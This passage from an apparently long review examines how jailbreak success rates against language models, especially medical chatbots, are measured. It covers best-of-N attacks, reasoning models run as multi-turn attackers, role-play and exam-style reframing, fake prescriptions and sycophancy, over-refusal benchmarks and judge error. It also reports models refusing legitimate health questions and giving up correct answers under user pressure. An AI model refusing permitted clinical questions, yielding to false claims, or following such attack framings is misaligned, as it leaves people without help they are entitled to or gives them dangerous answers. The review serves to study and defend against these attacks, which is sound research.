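where a and b are constants for each model. Under this law, every tenfold increase in tries shrinks −log(ASR) by the same factor. That is puzzling, because for any single request the chance of total failure should shrink much faster, exponentially in the number of tries. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, went back to the data and found that it does, request by request. The slow average comes from a minority of requests with tiny chances per try, which fall one after another as the budget grows. They proved that an exact power law with exponent b requires the number of requests with chance p to vary as p^(b−1) when p is close to zero. Llama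 3 8B didn't follow the power law, and its curve rose faster. Every one of its requests fell within the budget, so there was no stubborn remainder to slow the average down.

Forecasts therefore depend on the requests we learn least about from a small test. If an attack has a 0.1% chance of succeeding on each try, it will fail all 100 tries of a test 90% of the time, and the request will look immune. If the immune requests in the half-immune set really had a one in 100,000 chance per try, the results up to 1,000 tries would change by no more than half a percentage point, but after a million tries the attack would have succeeded on nearly every request.

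Forecasts have been fairly accurate when extrapolating to ten times as many tries. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries to predict the success rate of text attacks at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though their predictions were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead fitted a curve to how the chance of success varies across requests. From 100 tries, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline method.

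*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. Biroli ran up to 10,000 variants per request against five small open models and found that the exponent drifts as the number of tries grows. In his statistical model, the chances of success follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than Feng and colleagues assume. The two descriptions can agree over the range measured so far and still diverge beyond it. Biroli also questions reports that success eventually speeds up and becomes exponential. Once there are enough tries to break the hardest request in a test set of a few hundred, the measured success rate must rise sharply towards 100%, even if harder requests exist outside the set. Most of his experiments added random noise to a model's internal representation of the text, which an outside attacker can't do, although the structure of his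 statistical model also held for changes to letters.

The formula also holds only if the tries are independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a best-of-N figure is meaningful only if the tries differ, so either the text or the system's response has to vary by chance. If an attacker sends identical text to a model that always picks the most probable token and the first try fails, the hundredth usually will too.

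Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge mislabels one harmless answer in 1,000 as a success, 1,000 tries will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The figure was 50% when a language model assessed the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review.

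### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR's attacker rewrites a single prompt, but Hagendorff and colleagues had their attackers hold a whole conversation with the target. The attackers were four reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden notes before they answer. Each was instructed to extract forbidden information from nine target models over ten turns. The 70 requests covered seven categories, including poison, drugs and self-harm. Three judge models scored every answer from 0 to 5, and only a 5, meaning detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a jailbreak. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, so they graded their own answers. On a sample of 100 answers, however, the judges' average scores agreed closely with the researchers' own.

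The headline success rate is 97.14%, which the survey mentioned above repeats as the attackers' overall rate. It means that 68 of the 70 requests got a score of 5 from at least one of 36 pairings of attacker and target. With that many attempts, a success rate of about 9% per conversation would be enough to produce this result if the pairings were independent and equally strong.

The share of requests broken by at least one of the four attackers was 90% for DeepSeek-V3, 61.43% for GPT-4o, 34.29% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.86% (two of 70) for Claude 4 Sonnet. The attackers differed almost as widely as the targets. DeepSeek-R1 broke 90% of the requests on at least one target and Grok 3 Mini broke 87.14%, but Qwen3 235B broke only 12.86%. It often revealed its plan to the target, or mixed up its role and acted to prevent the jailbreak.

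The requests almost never worked when they were put directly to the targets. The worst case was DeepSeek-V3, at 4.28%. This control shows that the conversations made the difference. Hagendorff and colleagues also argue that the attackers' reasoning was essential, because an attacker without reasoning training (also DeepSeek-V3) got a harm score of 5 in only four of 900 answers. That claim is less certain, because the same attacker's average harm score was 0.885, higher than the 0.55 of Qwen3 235B, which does reason. Reasoning was evidently not enough to make an attacker effective, and a single control model is too little evidence that it was necessary.

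The study's most important practical claim is that jailbreaking has become cheap and needs no expertise. The attackers did work without supervision, but they followed instructions that the researchers had refined through extensive testing and did not publish. A brief order to jailbreak the target appeared to fail. The researchers also couldn't check whether all the harmful answers were accurate, which matters a great deal when an answer concerns a poison or a dose.

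They tried one defence, which added a fixed reminder to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had turned harmful. With the reminder in place, only five of 900 attacking messages to DeepSeek-R1 led to a score of 5, on a random subset of the requests. They did not measure how many legitimate conversations the reminder would disrupt.

### Newer models and medical models

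Automated attacks still succeed against models released since that study, though the published tests are small. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested an attacking model against three leading models of early 2026, with five conversations each. The attacks succeeded in two conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and in one each with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Two successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 85%, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. The attacking model also refused to write three of the attacks meant for Gemini, which makes Gemini's result look better than it should. Three of the four successes came in the first round, before the attacker had any response to learn from. In a larger test, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), adaptive and persuasive attacks accounted for well over 90% of the confirmed jailbreaks of both models.

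Gradient search can also attack medical models through the images they read. Pixel values, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts, so a program with access to the model's weights can follow the gradient directly and alter a scan with noise that a person may not notice. *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations* (Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani, 2025) tests this attack, as well as GCG on the text, against two versions of LLaVA-Med, an open model that answers questions about medical images. The test set pairs 660 images with harmful questions, such as how to use a scan for insurance fraud.

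Both kinds of attack raised the rate of unsafe answers, but the models often gave them even without an attack. The older version complied with 72.6% of the harmful questions and the newer one with 61.5%. For the older version, even a perfect search could therefore add at most 27 points, and average brittleness can't exceed 0.27. Low brittleness here reflects a model that seldom refuses even when it isn't attacked. The absolute rates also overstate harmful compliance, because Xue and colleagues counted any answer without words such as "sorry" or "illegal" as compliance, including useless answers. Both models are small and build on general models from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about what a hospital might buy now.

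The defence they tested places examples of harmful questions, each followed by a refusal, before every new question. Two examples cut the older version's compliance with harmful questions from 72.6% to 17.9%, but raised the share of legitimate clinical questions it refused from 2.1% to 30.6%. With sixteen examples, it refused only 6.3% of legitimate questions but complied with 32.6% of harmful ones.

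## Requests that look legitimate

Many attackers tell the model a story in which a dangerous answer would be the right one, without ever running a search program. They may claim to be nurses, or say that a doctor has already approved the dose. Filters for strange text don't help here, because honest people send similar messages every day.

### Harm that depends on context

A hospice nurse asks a chatbot how much morphine a dying patient can safely have in a day. Without the figure, her patient may be left in pain. A suicidal person with a relative's morphine at home could send the same sentence, and the same correct answer could help to kill them. The harm depends on who is asking, what they have access to and what they will do next.

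To make this exact, let x be the text the model receives, a a possible answer and c a context. Let h(a, c) be the harm that answer a does in context c. The model never observes c, so it can at best consider

expected harm of a = sum over c of P( c | x ) · h(a, c)

where P( c | x ) is the share of people sending x who are in context c. A refusal is also a possible answer and can do harm of its own, such as the hospice patient's pain.

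Answering a request for help spreading a pathogen through a city does great harm in nearly every context, so the share of requests that comes from each context hardly matters. The harm from answering a question about a dose is close to zero for most people who ask and enormous for a few, so the right decision depends on those shares, which the model can only estimate roughly.

An attacker tells a story to change that guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people send the morphine question and say they are nurses, and that 990 of them are telling the truth. If the model answers, it helps the 990 nurses but endangers the other ten people, whom it could protect only by refusing the nurses too. All 1,000 messages are the same, so no amount of medical knowledge or refusal training would let the model answer only the nurses without information from outside the messages.

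### Three people who say they are nurses

A nurse whose patient is in pain, a man who falsely claims to be a nurse, and a nurse who plans to harm a patient could all send the same message, and it would be impossible to tell from the text alone which of them sent it.

A check against a register of licences would catch the man, unless he had borrowed a real nurse's details, but it would pass both nurses. To stop the dangerous nurse, a hospital would have to rely on things outside the conversation, such as the patient's chart, the cabinet's drug count or a colleague's second signature. A general chatbot giving advice has none of these.

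The text of a request helps distinguish dangerous users from legitimate ones only when the two groups write differently. The man may give himself away by asking about his own body weight. The dangerous nurse may ask how to keep a drug from showing up in a blood test, which no bedside task requires. These clues help identify careless people, but anyone who can try again can leave them out.

Models also miss undisguised problems. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) tested 15 models on a request in which a junior doctor wants to send an identifiable patient's details to a supervisor over a private messaging app, and reports that all of them failed. The doctor in the scenario is genuine and means well, so an identity check would not have prevented the failures.

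### What each kind of story exploits

An attacker can exploit a medical model by claiming a false professional identity, because a useful model should answer clinicians differently from the public but usually can't check who is writing.

Invented evidence works because a model that can't check outside records can judge a citation or prescription only by how plausible it looks. A study in *JAMA Network Open* used fabricated evidence, and testers gave Doctronic's system a false regulatory bulletin.

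Fictional framing can give a request a harmless purpose without making the answer any safer. A novelist may want a poisoner to sound competent, but a correct dose is just as usable when a character states it. This is an example of what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, because going along with the story conflicts with refusing.

Attacks over several turns use the earlier conversation to put pressure on the model. An attacker can begin with harmless questions and move towards the forbidden one in small steps. Because the model's earlier answers are part of its input, each step looks like a natural continuation. The attacker can also keep disagreeing until the model changes its answer.

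In *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025) had GPT-3.5 write attacks meant to elicit false health claims and kept 109 that worked. The largest group, with 32 attacks, set the request in an alternate reality or took on another perspective. Another 16 appealed to expertise or peer-reviewed sources, and 15 to leaked documents or new scientific proof. Blunt orders to ignore previous instructions were largely ineffective in early trials. The 109 attacks all came from one old model, and the counts for each type aren't success rates, because the researchers sent failed attacks back for rewriting.

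### Rewording questions to a medical model

In *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, Buskila (2026) tested whether such stories work on MedGemma-4B, a small open medical model. The test had 250 questions, 50 for each of five things the model must not do, according to Google's user documentation: state a specific dose, give a definite diagnosis, prescribe a treatment, rule on whether two drugs can be combined, and advise someone to skip emergency care.

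The model answered six versions of each question, three times per version, for a total of 4,500 answers. One version was the plain question, one repeated it, two added a blunt command, and another presented it as an exam question. The last attributed a false and often dangerous claim to the user's doctor and asked whether the model agreed. An attack succeeded if the answer gave the prohibited content, even with a disclaimer. The main judge was another language model.

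The overall success rate was 38.0%, including the plain questions, which succeeded 29.0% of the time. The exam framing succeeded 53.1% of the time and the cited doctor 43.7%. The blunt commands succeeded only about 32% of the time, and in paired tests Buskila could not distinguish their effect from chance. Success rates varied even more by topic.

| Prohibited content | Plain question | Exam framing | Cited doctor |
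|---|---|---|---|
| Definite diagnosis | 32.9% | 84.0% | 59.3% |
| Specific dose | 17.3% | 71.3% | 36.0% |
| Prescribed treatment | 5.3% | 18.0% | 47.3% |
| Advice to skip emergency care | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.3% |
| Verdict on a drug combination | 87.3% | 91.3% | 50.7% |

The exam framing worked best for requests for the kind of fact an exam would ask for. In one answer the model made up a dose of warfarin for a six-month-old baby. Citing a doctor was the only framing that often overcame the model's caution about emergencies. In one case the model agreed that someone should stay at home after a seizure lasting more than five minutes, because a doctor had supposedly advised it.

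The last row of the table is a poor measure of harm. When the model warned a user against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, the warning counted as a success because the model had given a verdict without leaving it to a clinician. For this reason, Buskila describes the success rate as a measure of conformity with policy, not of harm. Without the drug combinations, the average is 14.4% for plain questions, 43.5% for the exam framing and 42.0% for the cited doctor. The fall to 50.7% in the last row may also come partly from the scoring. The judge was told to count cited-doctor answers only if the model endorsed the doctor's claim, so a firm and correct "no" may no longer have counted.

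Unlike the exam framing, repeating the question doesn't change its substance. Repetition raised the success rate for doses from 17.3% to 36.0%, so the model's average brittleness on those questions must be at least 0.187.

Buskila also scored the answers with a program that matched patterns in the text and with a model that checked what each answer implied. All three judges agreed on only 36.1% of answers. The exam framing's success rate was 53.1%, 33.3% or 9.9%, depending on the judge. Buskila argues that the ranking of the versions survives a change of judge, which holds for the exam framing, first or second every time, but not for the cited doctor, which the pattern-matching program put last at 7.5%, below the plain question at 12.9%. All these results come from one model with about four billion weights, running without the classifiers or other outside safeguards that a product might add.

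### Role-play on medical ethics

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks in Deploying Large Language Models*, tested larger models with more elaborate stories. Their eight subjects included organ trading, hiding a positive HIV test, illegal drug production and inciting minors to suicide. For each subject they wrote three scenarios in which the user played a role, such as a police officer investigating organ traffickers, and asked questions over at least two turns. They tested seven models on all 24 scenarios, which gave 168 results.

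Direct questions on the same subjects almost never drew a harmful answer, but the role-play succeeded in 138 of 168 cases (82.1%). It succeeded in 38% of scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4, 63% with GPT-5, and 96% to 100% with each of the other five models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. These rates imply 143 successes rather than 138, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the overall finding.

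An attack could count as successful even if the model gave only general information with a warning, but 72.6% of all the answers contained detailed, usable steps. The experiment judged answers by Chinese medical ethics, which treats advice on commercial surrogacy as a violation. Some other countries allow commercial surrogacy, so some answers counted as harmful would be lawful there. Every attack combined a role, a scenario and several turns, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

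Huang and colleagues tried the same approach on bomb-making as a comparison and found that the models resisted it better. They suggest this is because training data contain many clear examples about bombs but few about the varied ways of breaking medical ethics. This explanation fits the idea of mismatched generalisation, but they did not test it.

Claude got its better score by treating users' stated identities as doubtful in its reasoning and then directing them elsewhere, for example sending lawyers to public case records. The drawback is that a real lawyer or hospice worker would have been treated the same way. Huang and colleagues recommend checking users' identities before a model releases sensitive information. That would help against someone posing as a nurse, but not against a real nurse who is dangerous, and probably no register could confirm that someone is a novelist.

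### Users who are honestly mistaken

Buskila's question citing a doctor could come from a patient who misheard her doctor, in which case nobody is attacking the model. If the model agrees with her, it shows what researchers call sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Refusing to answer may stop an attacker from getting information that safeguards should withhold, but it leaves a mistaken patient, who would want to be corrected, with her false belief.

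The text of a request often doesn't show whether the user is lying or mistaken either. The kidney patient who lied to the renewal assistant could have sent the same message in good faith if she had misunderstood her physician. Checking her record would catch the false information in both cases.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, measured sycophancy in 1.2 million trials, using 500 medical questions and five open models. When the question came with a false claim, the models gave a wrong answer that agreed with the claim 2.53% of the time. When the user disagreed only after the model had answered correctly, the model gave up its correct answer 6.99% of the time. That rate was 5.05% for users who presented themselves as laypeople and 9.01% for those who presented themselves as physicians. Adjusted for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in were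 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician.

Putting the verified answer in the system prompt cut the rate after a challenge only from 7.80% to 6.30%. One of the five models, GPT-OSS-120B, had the lowest rate after a challenge (0.41%) but also judged all the answers, including its own, though its judgments agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample of 480 trials.

Several fabricated sources raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08% when they appeared in the opening question, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% when they appeared after the model had answered. The models' written reasoning suggests that they examined the sources more closely after they had given an answer.

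In another experiment, the effect of a forgery depended on the model. Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, asked four small open models yes-or-no questions about medical scans. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user disagreed for up to ten turns and, in half the conversations, attached a crude fake prescription. The models gave up 80.1% of their correct answers, most of them at the first challenge. With one script, the prescription raised the share of correct answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave up from 45.9% to 89.6%. With another, it lowered the share for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B from 77.7% to 50.9%.

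A model can also say that a document is forged and still follow it. In 385 conversations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B first rejected the forged prescription and kept its correct answer, but it then gave up that answer in 77% of them. A company that tests its model by checking whether it objects to false documents could therefore badly overestimate the model's resistance to them.

Quoting a single rate for sycophancy would be misleading, given the gap between 7% and 80%. Ahmed and colleagues used images, smaller models and questions with only one alternative answer, and their user kept pushing. Neither figure is an attack success rate, since nobody searched for the most persuasive wording, but they show a tendency that an attacker could exploit.

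Tone, like claimed authority, can affect a model's answer. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) added wrong opinions from other physicians to exam questions. Confident wording misled the models more than tentative wording, and GPT-4o, now an old model, was the most easily misled on one exam set. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) found, using simulated patient questions, that a patient's phrasing can sway the answer even when she makes no false claim.

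### Refusing legitimate questions

A developer could defeat most of these stories by making a model refuse anything that might be dangerous in some context, but the model would then refuse the hospice nurse too. In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this kind of over-refusal in 30 models. They point out that people who meet repeated refusals may turn to less reliable sources.

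Researchers began with 2,306 harmful health requests and had a language model rewrite them as borderline but supposedly harmless ones. Seven moderation models screened the results, and 31,920 were judged not harmful by at least four of them. The hardest subset contains about 1,000 requests that at least ten of the 30 tested models had refused.

| Model | Refusals on the hardest subset |
|---|---|
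| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.1% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 47.6% |
| Meditron-7B | 6.9% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1% |

These rates overstate how often the models refuse everyday requests, because the subset includes only requests that at least ten of the 30 models had already refused. The average model was therefore bound to refuse at least a third of them, and it refused about 42%. Zhang and colleagues also tested the original harmful requests. The GPT models again refused the most, Qwen-Max refused fewer than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models, and the specialised medical models were among those that refused the fewest. Hardly any model refused harmful requests often and the supposedly harmless ones rarely.

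The "harmless" requests may not all be harmless. The rewriting instructions told the model to keep the original intention and avoid language that might trigger moderation systems, which is close to telling it to write a jailbreak. One of the resulting requests asks how to recolour images of skin lesions so that they support a false account. Fifteen models refused it, arguably correctly. Zhang and colleagues count such refusals as errors, but another test might have counted the answers as successful attacks. Qwen-Max's near-perfect score may therefore partly reflect a failure to notice harmful intent.

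The same model can make both kinds of error. MedGemma-4B refused nearly half of this subset, but in Buskila's test it gave a specific dose in 71.3% of cases when the question was framed as an exam item. The two tests used different questions, but the results suggest that its refusals depend heavily on how a request is phrased.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often models gave a safe answer that was at least partly useful, instead of refusing. A chatbot could tell the hospice nurse that the right dose of morphine depends on the patient's previous opioid use and kidney function, and refer her to the hospice's pharmacist for the figure. This would give her some help while telling the person in crisis little he could use to harm himself. Such an answer can have a lower expected harm than either a full answer or a refusal, even though the asker's identity is still unknown.

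## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of requests, that end in an answer judged unsafe. The rate depends on which requests testers choose, how many tries they give each one, what they count as unsafe, and who judges the answers. Two careful teams can therefore report very different rates for the same model.

### Attempts and requests

Suppose a tester sends n requests to a model, k times each. Let J(i, j) be 1 if the judge counts the answer to try j of request i as unsafe, and 0 otherwise. The tester can then report either of two rates:

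rate per attempt = (sum of all J(i, j)) / (n · k)

rate per request = (number of requests with at least one J(i, j) = 1) / n

Here is an invented test of ten requests with 20 tries each.

| Request | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers in 20 tries | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Twelve of the 200 attempts succeeded, so the rate per attempt is 6%. Seven of the ten requests succeeded at least once in 20 attempts, so the rate per request is 70%. The 70% rate is the relevant one for an attacker who will repeat a request 20 times, because the 6% rate describes only a single attempt.

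Mixing the two up can easily make a new attack look good. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken it to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, which the tester should first define by stating what attackers want, what they can do and what counts as success. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying quantities are comparable and the tests measure them accurately.

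Testing each request only once can also miss changes that matter to a persistent attacker. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature (how much chance enters the sampling), the average success rate on a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the chances of success for individual prompts became much more varied. An attacker who can retry gains most from prompts that work occasionally, and a single-try average doesn't show how many such prompts exist.

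### What to test and what to call unsafe

Nobody has a list of everything attackers want from a medical chatbot, so every set of test requests is partly arbitrary. Leaving out drug combinations, one of Buskila's five topics, halved the attack success rate for MedGemma on plain questions.

The attack success rate depends just as much on how a study defines "unsafe". Buskila counted a specific dose as a success even if the model added a disclaimer. In *SceneJailEval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues set different criteria for each of 14 kinds of request. For professional advice, they check whether the answer lacks a necessary warning. An answer must meet all the criteria for its kind to count as a jailbreak, so a dose with a proper warning would probably not count. Jiang and colleagues note that studies often report inconsistent rates even for the same requests and models.

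A definition of an unsafe answer can be precise enough for anyone to apply consistently and still have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of calling an answer unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". They add that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusing, an assumption that researchers increasingly question. That assumption works badly in medicine, where warning someone not to take two drugs together is safer than refusing to discuss them.

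### When the judge is wrong

Large tests produce far more answers than people can read, so a program usually scores them. Early programs often only checked for refusal phrases, so they counted vague, wrong or irrelevant answers as successful attacks.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that the scoring methods of the time greatly overstated jailbreak success compared with human judgement. One reason was that jailbreaks that got past refusal training tended to make the model less capable, so the attacker got a poor answer. The paper's replacement method scores how specific and credible an answer is, as well as whether the model refused. The paper tested models from 2024 and earlier, so the size of the effect may be different now.

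Better automatic judges still mislabel many answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judges with human labels on 6,642 answers that four open models had given to harmful requests, most of them under attack. On average, the judges agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than a coin flip would. Attacks that rely on random variation benefited especially from the judges' mistakes.

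That result is less serious than it sounds, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already rated harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Still, a reported success rate is made up of these doubtful answers. People also labelled only whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work, so even their labels don't measure whether an answer could be used to cause harm.

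Judge error matters most when real successes are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are unsafe. A judge catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, or about 20 answers. The tester then reports 29 successes, a rate of 2.9%, when the true rate is 1%. The judge's precision, the share of its flagged answers that are unsafe, is 31%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported rate by the precision, which here gives 0.9%. This removes the false successes but doesn't add back the unsafe answer the judge missed.

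Wrongly flagged answers often distort the rate per request more than the rate per attempt. In the table above, suppose a pharmacist reads the 12 flagged answers and finds that those for requests D, E, F and G were harmless. The rate per attempt falls from 6% to 4%, while the rate per request falls from 70% to 30%. Attacks that use the judge's score to guide their search make such errors more likely, because the search may find text that causes the judge to flag a harmless answer.

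### A campaign against two recent models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the large test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 mentioned earlier. Franco heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, and the test used the laboratory's own attack software. The test covered 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety. The attacker was an open model that does not refuse requests, and it could only send messages to the targets.

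The campaign used four families of attack. Tree search (TAP) develops several versions of a prompt at once and keeps the promising ones. PAIR, described earlier, rewrites a prompt in response to each refusal. Persuasion (PAP) rewords the request once, for example by appealing to authority, and gets no feedback from the target. h4rm3l applies six fixed disguises, such as encodings and ciphers.

A fast automatic scorer flagged apparent successes during the attacks. Three models from different companies (Qwen3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT 5.5) then judged each one, and an apparent success counted only if at least two models rated it harmful.

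| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 901 of 7,826 (11.51%) | 477 of 7,826 (6.10%) |
| PAIR | 347 of 4,346 (7.98%) | 162 of 3,766 (4.30%) |
| Persuasion | 287 of 7,826 (3.67%) | 42 of 7,826 (0.54%) |
| Fixed disguises | 85 of 46,956 (0.18%) | 21 of 46,956 (0.04%) |
| Total successes | 1,620 | 702 |

The PAIR row can't be used to compare the models because the attack covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 but only 27 for Fable 5, where a software bug stopped it. The missing subcategories could have raised or lowered Fable 5's 4.30% success rate. Franco calls that rate a lower bound, but only the count of 162 successes is one.

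The meaning of an "attempt" also differs from row to row. For tree search, it is a whole search of up to three rounds, with several prompts in each round. For PAIR, it is up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams. For a fixed disguise, it is one transformed request, and each request was transformed in six ways. If each success with a disguise fell on a different request, the rate per request would be 1.1% for Opus 4.8 and 0.3% for Fable 5. Tree search would then succeed about 11 times as often as the disguises against Opus 4.8, rather than 64 times as often, which is the ratio of the printed percentages. Franco's main conclusion, that attacks which adapt to the model beat fixed disguises, still holds. Most of the successful searches needed only one or two rounds, so persistence alone doesn't explain their advantage.

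The averages depend heavily on the mix of requests. Against Opus 4.8, tree search succeeded on 3.0% of requests about intellectual property and 27.6% of those about child safety. For medical advice, 0.3% of all attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, one of its lowest rates, and 0.7% against Fable 5, a middling rate for that model. But six of the eight attempts on each medical request were fixed disguises, which almost never work. The share of medical requests on which an attack succeeded could be as high as about 2% for Opus 4.8 and 6% for Fable 5.

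Franco does not report how many apparent successes the panel rejected, so readers can't tell how unreliable the first scorer was. The panel saw only the answers that scorer had flagged, and could therefore remove false successes but not add missed ones. One of its three judges confirmed 99% to 100% of what it saw, so a majority needed only one of the other two. A later revision of the study had five models judge the flagged answers and required four to agree. The totals fell to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and 620 for Fable 5, and the tree-search rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 11.5% to 8.5%.

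Some testers report the cost of a successful attack instead of a percentage. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one technique that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models, and Fable 5 was one of two that withstood the attacks. Franco's 702 successes are compatible with this result, because a search tailored to each request can succeed on 6% of them even if no single technique works on most requests in a domain.

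### How much a small test can show

Even a perfect judge can't make a small test precise. An exact 95% interval contains every true rate that would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one with a probability of 2.5% or more. If an attack succeeds in all 5 of 5 runs, the lowest such rate p satisfies

p^5 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.48

The attack could therefore fail about half the time and still have produced a perfect score. If it fails in all of 300 runs, the highest compatible rate satisfies

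(1 − p)^300 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.012

An attack that fails in all 300 runs could still have a true success rate of about 1%, which would matter a great deal to a service that received thousands of such attacks.

| Successes | Runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 0% to 52% |
| 0 | 30 | 0% to 12% |
| 0 | 300 | 0% to 1.2% |

Large tests can instead have misleadingly narrow intervals. Franco's tree-search rate for Opus 4.8 has an interval of roughly 10.8% to 12.2%, but the stricter panel of judges produced a rate of 8.5%, well outside it. The interval accounts only for random variation, not for the choice of judges.

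These calculations also assume that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario are not. Suppose a tester writes one story about a patient who wants a stopped drug renewed and sends it 300 times. Every run has the same drug, lie and wording, so if the first fails, the second is more likely to fail too. The 300 runs give a good estimate of the success rate for that story, but almost no information about the rate for a patient who tells a different one.

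Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of runs,

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the runs of one scenario are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With 30 scenarios run ten times each, the 300 runs are worth 300 if ρ is 0, about 55 if it is 0.5, and 30 if it is 1. If none of the runs succeeded, the data can't show which of these applies. The cautious reading is then no success in 30 runs, which allows a true rate of up to 12%.

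Large totals in this literature call for the same caution. Ping and colleagues ran 1.2 million trials on 500 medical questions, and Buskila collected 4,500 answers to 250 questions. Both studies can estimate very precisely how models handle those questions, but they provide much less evidence about how the models would handle new ones.

### Whether test prompts resemble real messages

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies from January 2023 to September 2025 that tested how well models hold up when someone alters their medical input. Two physicians judged whether a practising clinician could plausibly put each study's questions to a model in routine work. They rated the questions plausible in 11 studies, implausible in 19 and mixed in three.

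Fifteen of the 19 implausible studies relied on "intentional misrepresentation" (the review's term), such as hidden instructions in an image or a demand to explain why a wrong answer is right. Three used input that no clinic would produce, such as notes with key words replaced by a masking symbol, and one swapped the patient's basic attributes. The plausible group included Lim and colleagues' test with mistaken opinions from other physicians.

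Chang and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't support decisions about deploying these models in clinical decision support. That seems right for a hospital that wants to know how a model will perform with honest doctors and messy notes. Chang and colleagues still consider adversarial tests essential for finding technical failures and want both kinds of test.

The reviewers' criterion fits the renewal assistant less well, because it is based on what a clinician would plausibly write. Patients who want a drug back have a motive to lie, and such lies are ordinary for a service that issues drugs to the public. A test can therefore be realistic as an attack even if it is implausible as clinical communication. Some of the coding is also debatable. The review classifies a study of whether small talk distracts ChatGPT as intentional misrepresentation, though real patients and doctors often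 make small talk. The reviewers acknowledge that their judgements were partly subjective.

### Why the rate is not the frequency of harm

To get from a success rate to harm in use, one needs several numbers that these tests don't measure:

harmful events = conversations × share that are attacks × success rate × share of successes that lead to harm

The 11.5% is a share of harmful requests attacked with an automated search, and very few ordinary conversations resemble those. Rates like this therefore don't establish Franco's claim that millions of interactions a day mean a steady stream of harmful outputs, though the claim may be true. As an invented example, if a service has a million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is an attack of this kind, the model gives about 12 harmful answers a day. If one in 100 is, it gives 1,150. Franco tested the models without the classifiers and monitoring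 that a product may add, which would lower both figures. The number of answers that injure anyone would also depend on what people do with them.

The formula also leaves out ordinary error, which could easily do more harm in total, because honest patients far outnumber attackers.

An operator also cannot measure the share of attacks once and rely on it. If someone posts a working jailbreak online, more people will try it, and each will start with a wording that already works. The share of attacks and their success rate then both rise, although the model has not changed.

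## Success rates measured in medical advice

Two studies of attacks on medical chatbots report success rates of about 94%, but they define success differently. In one, hidden instructions made models recommend unsafe treatments to simulated patients. In the other, a program altered exam questions until models that had answered them correctly got them wrong. Other tests with health-related prompts have produced rates from about 30% to nearly 90%.

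### Hidden instructions in a patient's message

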